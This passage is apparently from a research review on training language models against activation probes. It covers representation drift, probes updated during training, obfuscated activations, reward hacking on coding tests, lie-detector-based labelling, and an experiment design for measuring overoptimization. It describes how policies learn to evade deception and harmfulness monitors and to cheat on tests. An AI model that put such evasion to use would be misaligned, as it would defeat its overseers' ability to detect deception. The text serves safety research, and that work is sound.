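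| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| One linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| One linear probe, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16 non-linear probes, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16 non-linear probes, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 16 non-linear probes, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 |

For comparison, the original Llama model, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. DPO on 750 pairs of answers lowered Mistral's score to 0.15 but Llama's only to 0.52.

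Small differences in this table mean little, because scores can change when the same versions are scored again on the same 40 prompts. In a second set of scores elsewhere in the paper, the Llama model trained with an updated linear probe gets 0.35 instead of 0.22. The gap between fixed and updated probes is large enough to remain in the second set, where it is 0.23 for one linear probe on Llama and 0.54 for the 16 non-linear ones.

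Honesty also improved on 100 prompts from MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and to 0.75 with 16 linear ones. Utility stayed close to its original level. All the honesty results come from updated probes, so only the harmfulness results provide evidence that updating matters.

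The honesty gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best step of each run using the same 100 prompts that measured the gains. A score near 0.5 on 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.05. If 30 versions of a model were equally honest and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.10 too high on average. Successive versions make similar errors on the same prompts, so the inflation should be smaller than that. Inflation can't explain the rise of 0.28, but the rise of 0.16 is less certain. The harmfulness results don't have this problem, since the team chose the step on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

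MASK is also a good gold measure here because its judge probably doesn't share many errors with the proxy. The probes came from a different dataset, and before training, a probe fitted on that dataset separated honest from dishonest MASK answers with an AUROC of only 0.73. Training therefore improved honesty even on prompts where the proxy was mediocre. The honesty score would count evasions as honest, but Libon and colleagues report that the answers stayed coherent and relevant. The improvements came from challenging false premises or admitting what the original model had concealed.

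### Disrupted text and the choice of gold

The models trained with updated harmfulness probes rarely refused. A language model sorted their answers into eight categories, and explicit refusals made up at most 1% at the chosen steps. Some answers reinterpreted the request. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text. For example, when asked for a strategy for posting fake reviews, the model counted from 1 to 61.

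Nothing in the training favours a coherent answer to a harmful prompt. The probe loss depends only on activations, and the KL term and the utility tests cover only harmless prompts. A model can therefore become completely incoherent on harmful prompts without any of these measures getting worse.

A harm score can't detect the breakdown either, because gibberish is as harmless as a refusal. It is a valid gold measure of whether the model gives less harmful help, but not of whether it has learned to handle harmful requests well. The categories are a better gold measure of the latter, and they show a much less impressive result.

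Even so, disruption can't easily explain the whole fall in harm. If disrupted answers score zero and the rest are as harmful as before training, about 92% of Mistral's answers would have to be disrupted to bring its average from 0.73 down to 0.06. If only half were disrupted, the other half would have to average 0.12, far below 0.73.

Further training also easily removed the new behaviour. Libon and colleagues trained the Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harm score of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the original Llama model rose from 0.11 to 0.12. Removing the refusal direction instead affected the original Llama model more, raising its score from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. A low harm score at the end of training therefore doesn't show how well the behaviour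 will last.

### Moved representation or missing labels?

Each probe update reused the 1,500 answers and labels from the first fit, whereas repeated labelling for reward models adds judgments of the policy's new answers. Between updates, only the activations that the current model computed for the old answers changed. If refitting to these activations made a useless signal effective, the fixed probes must have failed because the model's representation had changed, not because the policy's new text was unlabelled.

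The fixed probe's scores support this inference, because its average scores for harmful and harmless answers fell together during training. In a hypothetical example, harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2. If the activations shift so that every score drops by 3.5, the new scores are −1.5 and −5.5. The hinge loss is then zero for both and the probe no longer flags anything, but it still ranks the answers as before. A new threshold of −3.5 would separate them again.

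Probes fitted from scratch confirm that the information was still in the models after training. On models trained against fixed linear probes, the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 for Mistral and 0.90 for Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. On models trained against updated probes, the new probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty (0.99 before training).

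Shifts of this kind also happen when nobody trains against a probe. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a harmfulness probe and its threshold fixed across 16 public language model updates. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but in the worst case the share of harmless prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the first nine of their 18 comparisons, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned this share to its target without any new labels.

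Libon and colleagues also report that the updated probes rotated by up to about 90° from their original direction, but probes can differ nearly this much even when the model doesn't change. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fitted ten probes for one concept to different samples of text from a single, unchanged model. The probes' average cosine similarity was only 0.25, an angle of about 76°. Libon and colleagues used the same texts for every fit, which should reduce this variation, but interpreting the 90° rotation still requires a baseline from the original model.

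The runs with new probes largely rule out the possibility that updated probes reduced harm only because they were better fitted. A single updated linear probe got 5,000 fitting steps at the start and another 2,000 after each change to the model, or about 105,000 in all. Each new probe had only the original fitting schedule, yet harm fell by a similar amount.

The other is that each update gives the model a new loss to train against, so the model keeps changing. A fixed probe's hinge loss has no gradient once every token scores below −1, so training against it stops. Perhaps any replacement probe would have worked, whether or not it followed the concept to its new place. An experimenter could test this by resetting only the fixed probe's offset after each step, or by switching among several probes fitted before training. Libon and colleagues got similar results with a loss that never quite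 reaches zero, but they tried it only with updated probes.

A frozen reader, which is an unchanged copy of the original model, gives a more direct test of whether labels were missing. It is applied to the policy's new text with a probe built only from the old labels, but its activations for a given text can't change. If missing labels were the main problem, it should fail too. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this in the same harmfulness setting. They took the difference between average activations as the concept's direction and used the frozen reader's score along it as a reward in reinforcement learning. At the same utility, this led to less harm than the updated probes they tested, and probes remained more reliable on the trained model. The reader, the type of probe and the training method all changed together,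 so the improvement can't be attributed to freezing the reader alone. But the result does show that the original labels were enough for an effective signal.

The inference therefore holds for the failure of the fixed probes, though the study doesn't show exactly why updating fixes it. The inference doesn't extend to the disrupted text, where the missing labels do matter. The labelled answers taught the probe to tell harmful text from harmless text, but nobody labelled gibberish as a third, unacceptable kind. Updating reduces the gap between proxy and gold that comes from drift, but not the gap on unfamiliar text.

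Refitting doesn't always work either. Fel and colleagues describe two other ways a probe can lose a concept: training may erase it from the layer, or leave it there in a non-linear form that a linear probe can't detect. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a case of erasure where new probes lost accuracy along with the old ones. In a separate test of continued training, the accuracy of its old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Reversing a rotation of the activations corrected only about half of the drift, and full recovery required a transformation that also stretched them.

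A high AUROC after refitting also doesn't show that the probe works on the policy's own answers, because the main test used held-out answers from the same dataset as the probe's training data. In one harmless recipe from a trained model, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it may recognize a dangerous topic without being able to tell whether the answer is dangerous. For honesty, the old labels may also no longer match what the trained model believes.

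### Toxicity with one classifier as labeller and gold

Wehner and Fritz asked a year earlier whether probes still work after being used in training. They had Gemma-3-1B, a model without safety training, reply to toxic comments from an online discussion dataset, and a text classifier labelled its replies as toxic or not. They then trained linear probes to predict these labels from the average activation at layer 20, using 500 examples per probe.

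The experiments used the probe in two ways. In the DPO runs, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one. In a control run, the text classifier chose the pairs instead. In the supervised runs, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while incurring a penalty based on the probe's estimated probability of toxicity. In these runs, gradients passed through the probe, but its weights stayed fixed.

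| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, probes used in training | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

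Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. This rate was measured by the same text classifier that labelled the probes' data, which makes the classifier a poor gold standard. The 11% rate after training on pairs the classifier chose is a proxy score, so its lead over the probes is weak evidence that the classifier chose better pairs. For pairs chosen by a probe, the classifier's measurements have the same errors as the probe's labels.

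The differences are also small for a test on 100 comments with one run per condition. The fall from 23% to 14% could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 5.5 points if the two rates are independent. The supervised penalty's effect is three replies out of 100.

Wehner and Fritz were surprised that probes stayed accurate after DPO with probes but deteriorated after DPO with the text classifier. They suggest that a model has to keep the features a probe detects to learn the preferences derived from its scores. A simpler explanation for the high AUROC is that the probe scored all the replies before training began, using the original model's activations. Training therefore had no gradient through the probe and no updated probe scores to exploit.

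The decline under the text classifier may be partly noise. The old held-out probes still reached 0.866, so a well-fitted new probe should have done at least as well, but the new ones reached only 0.770. They may have had too few toxic replies to learn from, since that model produced the fewest.

The supervised runs are a milder version of Libon and colleagues' fixed-probe runs. When one probe was used in training, its AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. Refitting the probe raised it to 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think training lowered all the scores but mostly preserved their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the lost accuracy. Libon and colleagues later observed such a shift directly.

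### Deception penalties in reinforcement learning

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, examines deception in a more realistic task, in which a model learns to write code and can cheat on the tests that grade it. The study trained models with a penalty from a deception probe and sorted the resulting policies into three classes. An honest policy doesn't cheat. A policy with obfuscated activations writes deceptive text, but its activations have changed so that the probe no longer responds. An obfuscated policy writes a kind of deceptive text that the probe misses.

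When activations are obfuscated, a live reader misses deception that a frozen reader would still flag. The frozen reader may also miss deception by an obfuscated policy, because the error is in how the original probe scores the text. Telling an obfuscated policy from an honest one therefore requires an independent gold.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that activations drifted away from the probe with or without a penalty. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, as they expected from policy gradient theory. So if a live probe fails after such training, the penalty may not be the cause. But Wu and Tang found the directions for three related concepts almost unchanged after similar training on programming problems.

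In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) conclude instead that a reward penalty is enough to encourage drift, even with no gradient through the probe. They trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems and measured drift as the live score minus the frozen score. With an ordinary reward penalty, drift lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.37). The policy first exploited errors in how the probe scored its text, and drift followed once cheating was already common.

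The two findings may be compatible, because policy gradient can reinforce answers that benefit from drift even though it can't optimise for the drift directly. Showing that the penalty adds to drift requires comparing drift in runs with the penalty and otherwise identical runs without it. Fel and colleagues take a position between the two. In their experiments, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score, but deteriorated substantially when one did.

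Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and judges that were equally or more accurate before training. Random errors contain no pattern for a policy to learn. So a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work as a penalty.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that sufficiently strong KL regularization together with a sufficiently large penalty can produce honest policies. In the abstract for the ICML conference, "can" has become "reliably". A simple calculation suggests why both may be needed. Suppose that cheating earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average, and the probe catches a cheat with probability *q*. With a penalty of λ, honesty pays better when 1 − λ*q* < 0.4, or

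λ > 0.6/*q*.

If the probe catches 80% of cheats, the minimum penalty is 0.75. If the policy finds forms of cheating that the probe catches only 20% of the time, the minimum rises to 3. KL regularization penalizes the policy for moving to such unusual text, which keeps *q* from falling far.

A larger penalty also increases the reward gained from evasion. Reducing *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 adds 0.6λ to the expected reward of cheating, which is 0.45 when λ is 0.75 and 1.8 when λ is 3. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that strong or frequent penalties suppress cheating better but carry a greater risk of teaching evasion. Strong KL regularization keeps a policy close to its starting point, so the policy may be honest mainly because it has learned little. Its honesty should be assessed alongside how much of the task it has learned.

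### Curves over training steps

Libon and colleagues plot harm against training steps and against utility, and Wehner and Fritz plot toxicity against training steps. Neither plots a gold score against KL divergence. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, KL regularization is a training setting, and two policies trained with the same setting can reach different KL divergences.

The KL term in Libon and colleagues' loss can't supply the missing distance axis, because it covers only harmless prompts. It is also KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the usual order. If a policy answered every harmful request with gibberish and every other request as before, this term would be zero. Utility is a poor substitute for the same reason, since it barely changes while the answers to harmful prompts change completely.

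Curves over training steps can still show that a proxy has failed. When the probe loss reaches zero and the harm score stays above 0.40, the model has satisfied the proxy but still behaves badly, whatever the horizontal axis measures. This isn't strictly overoptimization, because the gold score stalled instead of falling. In the test on 40 new prompts, harm was slightly lower than before training. Curves over steps also show the order of events within a run. For example, Wong and colleagues found that drift came after the exploitation of text.

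Results reported by training step can't show how much a proxy improves behaviour for a given amount of policy movement. After 50 steps, a policy trained against a fixed probe has probably moved less than one trained against an updated probe, because there was soon little of the fixed probe's loss left to reduce. Updated probes may reduce harm more per nat, or they may simply move the policy further. The step at which a score peaks also depends on the learning rate and batch size, so it can't be compared with the peaks in the 2022 experiments. And because Libon and colleagues select the best step of each run and stop some runs when utility falls too far, the headline scores don't show what stronger optimization would do.

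The team has released its trained models, so other researchers could fill in much of what is missing. They could sample answers to harmful prompts from each model and average ln π(*y*) − ln π₀(*y*) to estimate the divergence on those prompts. They could also run the original model and the original probe over the same answers to get the frozen score, then measure how much of the fixed probe's failure came from drift.

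## Factuality, rubric and lie-detector readouts in training

Probes can also reduce how often training needs an expensive labeller. Three studies from 2026 used probes this way, and each reports a gain on at least one measure other than the probe's own score.

### Goodfire's corrections and retractions

Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters, to deal with false claims in its own long answers. The procedure has four steps:

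1. A localization probe reads the answer token by token and marks each span that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is at least 0.7, the model sees the claim again in a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim and writes a short continuation.
4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability that the continuation resolved the error. This estimate is the basis of the reward.

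In one answer, for example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won the World Series 12 times, then corrected the number to seven. All the probes were frozen during training.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data using web search. It checked nearly five million claims, each twice, and graded more than 600,000 corrections and retractions. The probes are small attention networks, not linear classifiers.

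Besides the probes, the reward depended on the original model's judgment of each continuation. Illegible continuations received −0.2 and vague ones received 0. These rules block some ways of gaming a probe, so the results don't show what would happen if a probe's score were the only reward.

### What training added and what checking added

Goodfire's reported 58% reduction in hallucinations is for the trained model running together with the probes. The probes flag claims as the model writes, the system inserts the corrections into the answer, and the reward probes help choose among 32 attempts at each correction. The table shows the effects of training and checking separately, with one attempt per correction. It gives the average number of false claims per answer, calculated from Goodfire's detailed results. With checking, the count excludes false claims that the model successfully corrected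 or retracted and includes true claims that it wrongly gave up.

| | Without checking | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | 12.0 |
| Trained model | 15.8 | 7.6 |

Training therefore reduced the count by 10% without the checking system and by 37% with it. Checking alone reduced it by 31%. Choosing among 32 attempts lowered the count with both only from 7.6 to 7.4, which gives the 58% total reduction. The reward applied to the corrections and retractions, so the 10% improvement in ordinary answers was a side effect.

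Most of the benefit of checking comes from preventing false claims. Once an answer contains a few corrections, the rest of it is more accurate. The model also makes about 7% fewer claims, but this explains only a small part of the improvement. A retracted claim counts as resolved even though the reader still sees it, followed by a sentence advising them to double-check it.

Training also made the model too willing to abandon true claims. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model stood by it 37% of the time, and the trained model almost never did. This is unsurprising, since only corrections and retractions earned reward. In about 3% of answers with inserted corrections, a wrong correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one of these, the model denied knowing the real court case it was discussing, then kept retracting what it wrote about the case.

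Gemini also judged the results, using the same prompts and tools that produced the probes' labels, much as the gold model did in the 2022 experiment. Because Gemini can search the web, it has information the probes lack and can catch many of their errors. But if Gemini rejects true claims about obscure people, the probes will learn to do so too, and the resulting retractions will raise the gold score. The team checked more than 500 examples by hand but does not report a rate of agreement.

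### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

The classification and localization probes still worked as a monitor when they read the trained model's activations. They caught about 61% of its false claims, compared with 62% for the original model, and 88% of the claims they flagged were false. They caught 56% when corrections were inserted into the answer. Training never rewarded a lower score from these two probes, so these results test whether the probes keep working under ordinary drift.

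The correction and retraction probes, which did supply the reward, are harder to assess. Goodfire used them to choose among 32 attempts by the trained model. The chosen attempts resolved 55.5% of the caught errors with the frozen reader and 55.3% with a live one, so the live probe evidently ranks attempts about as well as the frozen one. But a single attempt already resolved 52%, so even a probe that had failed completely could have lowered the result by only a few points. The test also can't detect a shift that changes all scores equally.

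Goodfire concludes that the model found it far easier to change its behaviour than its representations. The experiment didn't test that comparison, because with a frozen reader, a change in activations alone earns no reward. The probes did remain usable after 360 steps of ordinary drift, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep them as monitors.

Some evidence also suggests that the activations contain information that the model's own written judgements don't. The team took 256 attempts per error from the original model and chose among them using either the probes or the model's own written grades. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the caught errors and choosing with the written grades resolved 22%, compared with 17% for a single attempt. In an earlier version of the project, training against the written grades made the model hallucinate more.

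### Probes that grade answers against a rubric

Goodfire's probes needed hundreds of thousands of labels, but a linear probe can manage with far fewer. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on science questions that each come with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "uses the correct formula". The reward for an answer is

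Σ |*w*ⱼ| *p*ⱼ / Σ |*w*ⱼ|,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j* and *p*ⱼ the estimated probability that the answer meets it.

To get *p*ⱼ, the team gave the question, the answer and one criterion to Qwen3-1.7B, a small frozen model, and applied a linear probe to its activation at the last token. They fitted the probe on 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43. The policy was a separate model, Qwen3-4B-Base, so the scorer stayed fixed while the policy trained.

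The main alternative was a generative judge, a model that writes its verdict on each criterion. The team trained one policy per judge with GRPO and had GPT-4o score each policy's answers to 100 new questions. The policy scored 0.232 before training. The table also gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect agreement) and, where available, the average reward it gave late in training. The probes in the agreement test were trained on more labels than the probes used as rewards.

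| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Average reward at step 800 | GPT-4o's score for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | – | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | – | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.506 |
| 8B generative judge | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe produced the best policy, and the generative judge needed 10.7 times as much computing time. The saving in computing time is well established, but the lead in quality is uncertain because the 95% intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap heavily and there was only one training run per judge. GPT-4o is also not a neutral evaluator, because the probe was trained on its labels and the generative judge was not.

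Xie and colleagues made two more independent checks. Team members compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 72 pairs and the original's in 6, and were undecided about the other 22. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.8%, but a gain of this size on so few questions could be due to chance. Together the checks make it likely that training improved the answers, but neither compares the probe with the generative judge.

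Results from the larger probes suggest that accuracy on fixed answers is a poor basis for choosing a reward. The 8B probe agreed with GPT-4o best but trained the worst policy. By step 800, the probe gave nearly every sampled answer a reward of 1, while GPT-4o gave that policy's answers an average of 0.506. GPT-4o gave a zero to one answer that was full of repeated stray formatting. Xie and colleagues suggest that the probe's rewards for answers to the same prompt had become too similar for GRPO to learn from. Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of those rewards, which would magnify tiny differences that are probably meaningless. The averages come from only 32 answers per judge, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to sampling.

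### Lie detectors that choose the labeller

A readout can also influence training without being the reward. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, 2025) introduces Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD), in which a probe's output determines who labels each answer. An expensive labeller who can recognize lies reviews the answers that the probe flags, and a cheap one who is easily fooled reviews the others. Their preferences train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy.

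Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested the method on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. Each example in their dataset pairs a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. A linear probe reads the original model's middle layer, and they set its threshold to catch a chosen share of the lies, from 60% to 99%.

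The labellers are simulated. A lie that the probe misses is worth 2, a truthful answer 1, and a lie that it catches −1. By the logistic function, a missed lie then beats the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12%. If the probe catches a fraction *t* of the lies, the labels favour the lie in a share of pairs equal to

0.73(1 − *t*) + 0.12*t*.

This drops below half once *t* exceeds about 0.38, but a detector that only just passes that threshold can still be inadequate, because a reward model can learn what the missed lies have in common. The policy can then get more reward for lies of that kind than for telling the truth. Cundy and Gleave had already found that policies lied more as the detector caught fewer lies.

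The outside measure was undetected deception, meaning answers that GPT-4o classed as deceptive but the probe didn't flag. With a probe that caught 99% of lies in the dataset, the rate fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a statistically significant decline with model size in both the Llama and Qwen families when the probe caught at least 80% of lies. Below 80%, the trend was noisier, especially for Qwen.

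Better detection can't fully explain this trend, because the comparison holds the share of caught lies fixed. False alarms don't affect the simulated labels, since a truthful answer is worth 1 whether or not the probe flags it. Perhaps the lies that a probe misses on a larger model have less in common, which would give the reward model less of a pattern to learn.

Even 14% is a high rate of undetected lies for such a detector. If the policy's lies were like those in the dataset, at most 1% of its answers would be undetected lies, even if it lied every time. The probe must therefore miss at least 14% of the largest policy's answers that GPT-4o classed as lies. Training may have favoured lies that the probe misses, the probe may work less well on the policy's style, or GPT-4o may misclassify some honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues took the probe's scores from the original model, so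 drift in the policy's activations can't be the cause. Refitting the probe to the policy's activations changed the rates by no more than they vary between runs.

GPT-4o is a judge fairly independent of the probe in this study, because the probe's labels came from the dataset's pairs. The lies also contradict facts in the prompt, so they are easy to check. But the measure of undetected deception depends on the probe as well as the judge. A policy could lower it by telling more lies that the probe catches, so the total share of deceptive answers would be a better gold measure of honesty.

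The method's labelling cost depends on how many honest answers the probe flags. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, it flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama 70B. Probes fitted on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14% of Llama's honest answers, and 43% and 67% of Qwen 32B's. If 200 of 10,000 answers are lies, the expensive labeller reviews 180 lies plus about 29 honest answers at the 0.3% rate, or more than 6,500 honest answers at the 67% rate.

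A cheaper version, SOLiD-Defer, gives flagged answers a negative reward. It worked about as well when false alarms were rare, but each false alarm trains the reward model to penalize an honest answer.

### How far each study pushed its readout

| | Goodfire | Xie and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model the probe reads | Unchanged copy of the policy | Separate, smaller model | Original model, during labelling |
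| Use of the readout | Most of the reward | The whole reward | Choice of labeller |
| Source of the probe's labels | Gemini with web search | GPT-4o | Pairs in the dataset |
| Outside measure | The same Gemini system | GPT-4o, with human and exact checks | GPT-4o combined with the probe |
| Optimization | 360 steps | 800 steps | KL divergence held near 0.15 |

The amounts of optimization aren't comparable across these studies. Goodfire measured a divergence of 0.015 to 0.019 nats per token on claims in the trained model's ordinary answers, but didn't measure it on the corrections and retractions that earned the reward. Goodfire also replaced the reference model with the current policy during training, so the KL penalty doesn't determine the total distance from the starting model. Xie and colleagues report the strength of their KL penalty but compare the policies by training step.

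A gain measured at one stopping point doesn't show where the gold score peaks. In the earlier example of the reinforcement-learning formula (α = 1, β = 0.4), the gold score peaks near 20 nats, and it passes 1.5 at about 5 nats on the way up and again at about 53 nats on the way down. An experimenter with only a single measurement of 1.5 can't tell whether further training would raise or lower the score.

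Only Goodfire's results include the gold score at many training steps, and they may show it starting to fall. The trained model resolved 56% of caught errors at step 300 and 52% at step 360, and the share fell for all three random seeds. The model was attempting more corrections, which are harder than retractions, but the total still falls if a retraction counts as 0.65 of a correction, as the reward's cap suggests. False claims in ordinary answers also rose slightly, from 15.6 to 15.8. However, the share of resolved errors had dropped from 53% to 31% between steps 60 and 96 before recovering, so the later dip may be temporary too. Calling it overoptimization would also require evidence that the probes' scores were still rising. Best-of-n sampling from the original model produced no downturn up to 256 attempts, where the KL divergence from that model is at most ln 256, or 5.5 nats.

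In the rubric study, the 8B probe's run looks most like overoptimization, because its reward had reached the maximum while GPT-4o's score was still low. But that score was well above its value before training, and without GPT-4o scores from earlier steps, we can't tell whether it had fallen from a peak or was the highest the run reached. Hollinsworth and colleagues varied model size and detector quality at a single KL target, so their curves can't show a peak as KL divergence increases.

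## Designing a proxy–gold experiment for a readout

Yeung and Ramaswamy ran each condition only once and had no frozen score. A fuller experiment needs both readers, several runs and a prediction made in advance. The design below uses one concept, whether a program written by the model is correct, because tests can check it.

### The claim, the golds and the data

The experimenter first writes down the claim and which results would count against it. For example, she might claim that rewarding a correctness probe makes the policy's programs correct more often up to some divergence, and that beyond that point the gold score falls by at least 5 points while the frozen score keeps rising.

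She then chooses two golds, a hidden test suite and a panel of programmers who read each program alongside its problem without knowing which policy wrote it. The programmers can catch a program that hard-codes the expected outputs, and the tests can catch bugs that a reader overlooks. She runs the tests at every checkpoint. The programmers cost more, so they grade programs only from the start, the predicted peak and the end of each run.

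Gold labels must never influence the probe, even indirectly, so the researcher can't use them to choose its layer or to decide which checkpoint to report. The probe's labels therefore come from a separate test suite, the label tests. She also splits the data by problem so that the probe isn't tested on answers to problems it saw in training.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) split programming problems this way, with about 3,200 for training, 450 for calibration, 450 for probes and 449 for the final test. They rewarded models for passing an incomplete test suite and used a complete one as gold. The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86, while the gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Overoptimization on programming tasks can therefore be large enough to measure.

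### A grid of probes

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. With a probe, the experimenter can vary the number of labels, the layer and the probe's capacity. A reasonable grid has six label counts from 100 to 30,000, three layers and three capacities (a linear probe and networks with one hidden layer of 10 or 1,000 units), for a total of 54 probes. All the probes can rank the same pool of answers, so running best-of-*n* on the whole grid takes little more compute than running it on one probe. Reinforcement learning needs a new run for each probe, so the experimenter might pick three that cover the range.

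The grid can also test Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that two reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this. If it holds for probes, an experimenter could predict the gold peak from held-out loss alone. The rubric probes give some reason to doubt that it does, since the policy trained on the probe that agreed best with GPT-4o was the worst.

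### Four arms from the same start

Every arm starts from the same policy and uses the same probe:

1. Best-of-*n*, with no change to the weights.
2. Reinforcement learning with a frozen reader.
3. Reinforcement learning with a live reader.
4. Reinforcement learning with a live reader and backpropagation through the probe.

| Pair | What differs | What a difference in gold suggests |
|---|---|---|
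| Best-of-*n* and frozen reader | Whether the weights change | Training has made common some answers that sampling rarely finds |
| Frozen and live reader | Which model's activations supply the reward | Drift has affected the reward and so the policy |
| Live reader without and with backpropagation | The readout term in the gradient | Direct pressure on the encoding has changed what the policy learns |

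The other three pairs each differ in two or more of these ways. The experimenter should compare best-of-*n* with the frozen-reader arm at equal proxy scores, not at equal KL divergence.

The fourth arm has to keep the policy term. Libon and colleagues differentiated the probe's loss on text the model had already sampled, which gives only the readout term. Comparing their method with ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore change both terms at once. If the fourth arm follows the sum of the two terms, it differs from the third only by the readout term.

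She records both readers' scores in all three training arms, regardless of which reader supplies the reward. The frozen-reader arm provides a baseline for drift. If, at 9 nats, the live score exceeds the frozen score by 0.04 in that arm and by 0.12 in the live-reader arm, rewarding the live score has added about 0.08 to the gap.

She can leave out the KL penalty, as Gao and colleagues did in most runs, and save checkpoints at KL divergences chosen in advance. Values of 0.25, 1, 2.25, 4 and 6.25 nats are evenly spaced in √KL, and later checkpoints can be further apart. The fourth arm also needs checkpoints at fixed numbers of steps, because its activations can change a lot while the KL divergence stays near zero.

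### Measurements at every checkpoint

At each checkpoint she records the live and frozen scores, the hidden-test score, the KL divergence, the AUROC of a refitted probe and a measure of general ability. She should also record how many programs run at all on the problems where the policy earns its reward, so that she doesn't miss a breakdown like Libon and colleagues' disrupted text. She should confirm that each checkpoint has loaded, for example by checking that its token probabilities differ from the original model's, because if loading fails without an error message, every checkpoint looks like the original.

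Averaging ln(π/π₀) over sampled answers gives an estimate of the KL divergence that is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* instead averages ½[ln(π/π₀)]², which is accurate only when the two policies are close. In the earlier yes-or-no example, this gives 0.29 nats instead of 0.37. Applied to whole answers at a true divergence of 20 nats, it would give at least 200, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. A better method is to compute the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each token of a sampled answer and add up the results. This sum is never negative and is correct on average.

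She also needs to score the same inputs at every checkpoint, so that she doesn't mistake a change in the text for a change in the model. Beigi and colleagues paired problems with a fixed set of candidate programs of four types: those that passed both the proxy and gold suites, those that passed the proxy suite but only partly satisfied the gold, those that passed the proxy suite but failed the gold, and those that failed the proxy suite. They recorded activations just before the model assessed each program.

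However, a fixed set doesn't show what changed inside the model. Beigi and colleagues computed their concept directions at step 200 and applied them to earlier checkpoints. A rising score could mean that the concept was developing, or that the direction of an existing concept was rotating towards its position at step 200. Refitting the directions at each checkpoint would help distinguish these possibilities. The set should also include some late answers from a pilot run, because drift may affect only the kind of text an optimized policy writes.

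### Controls

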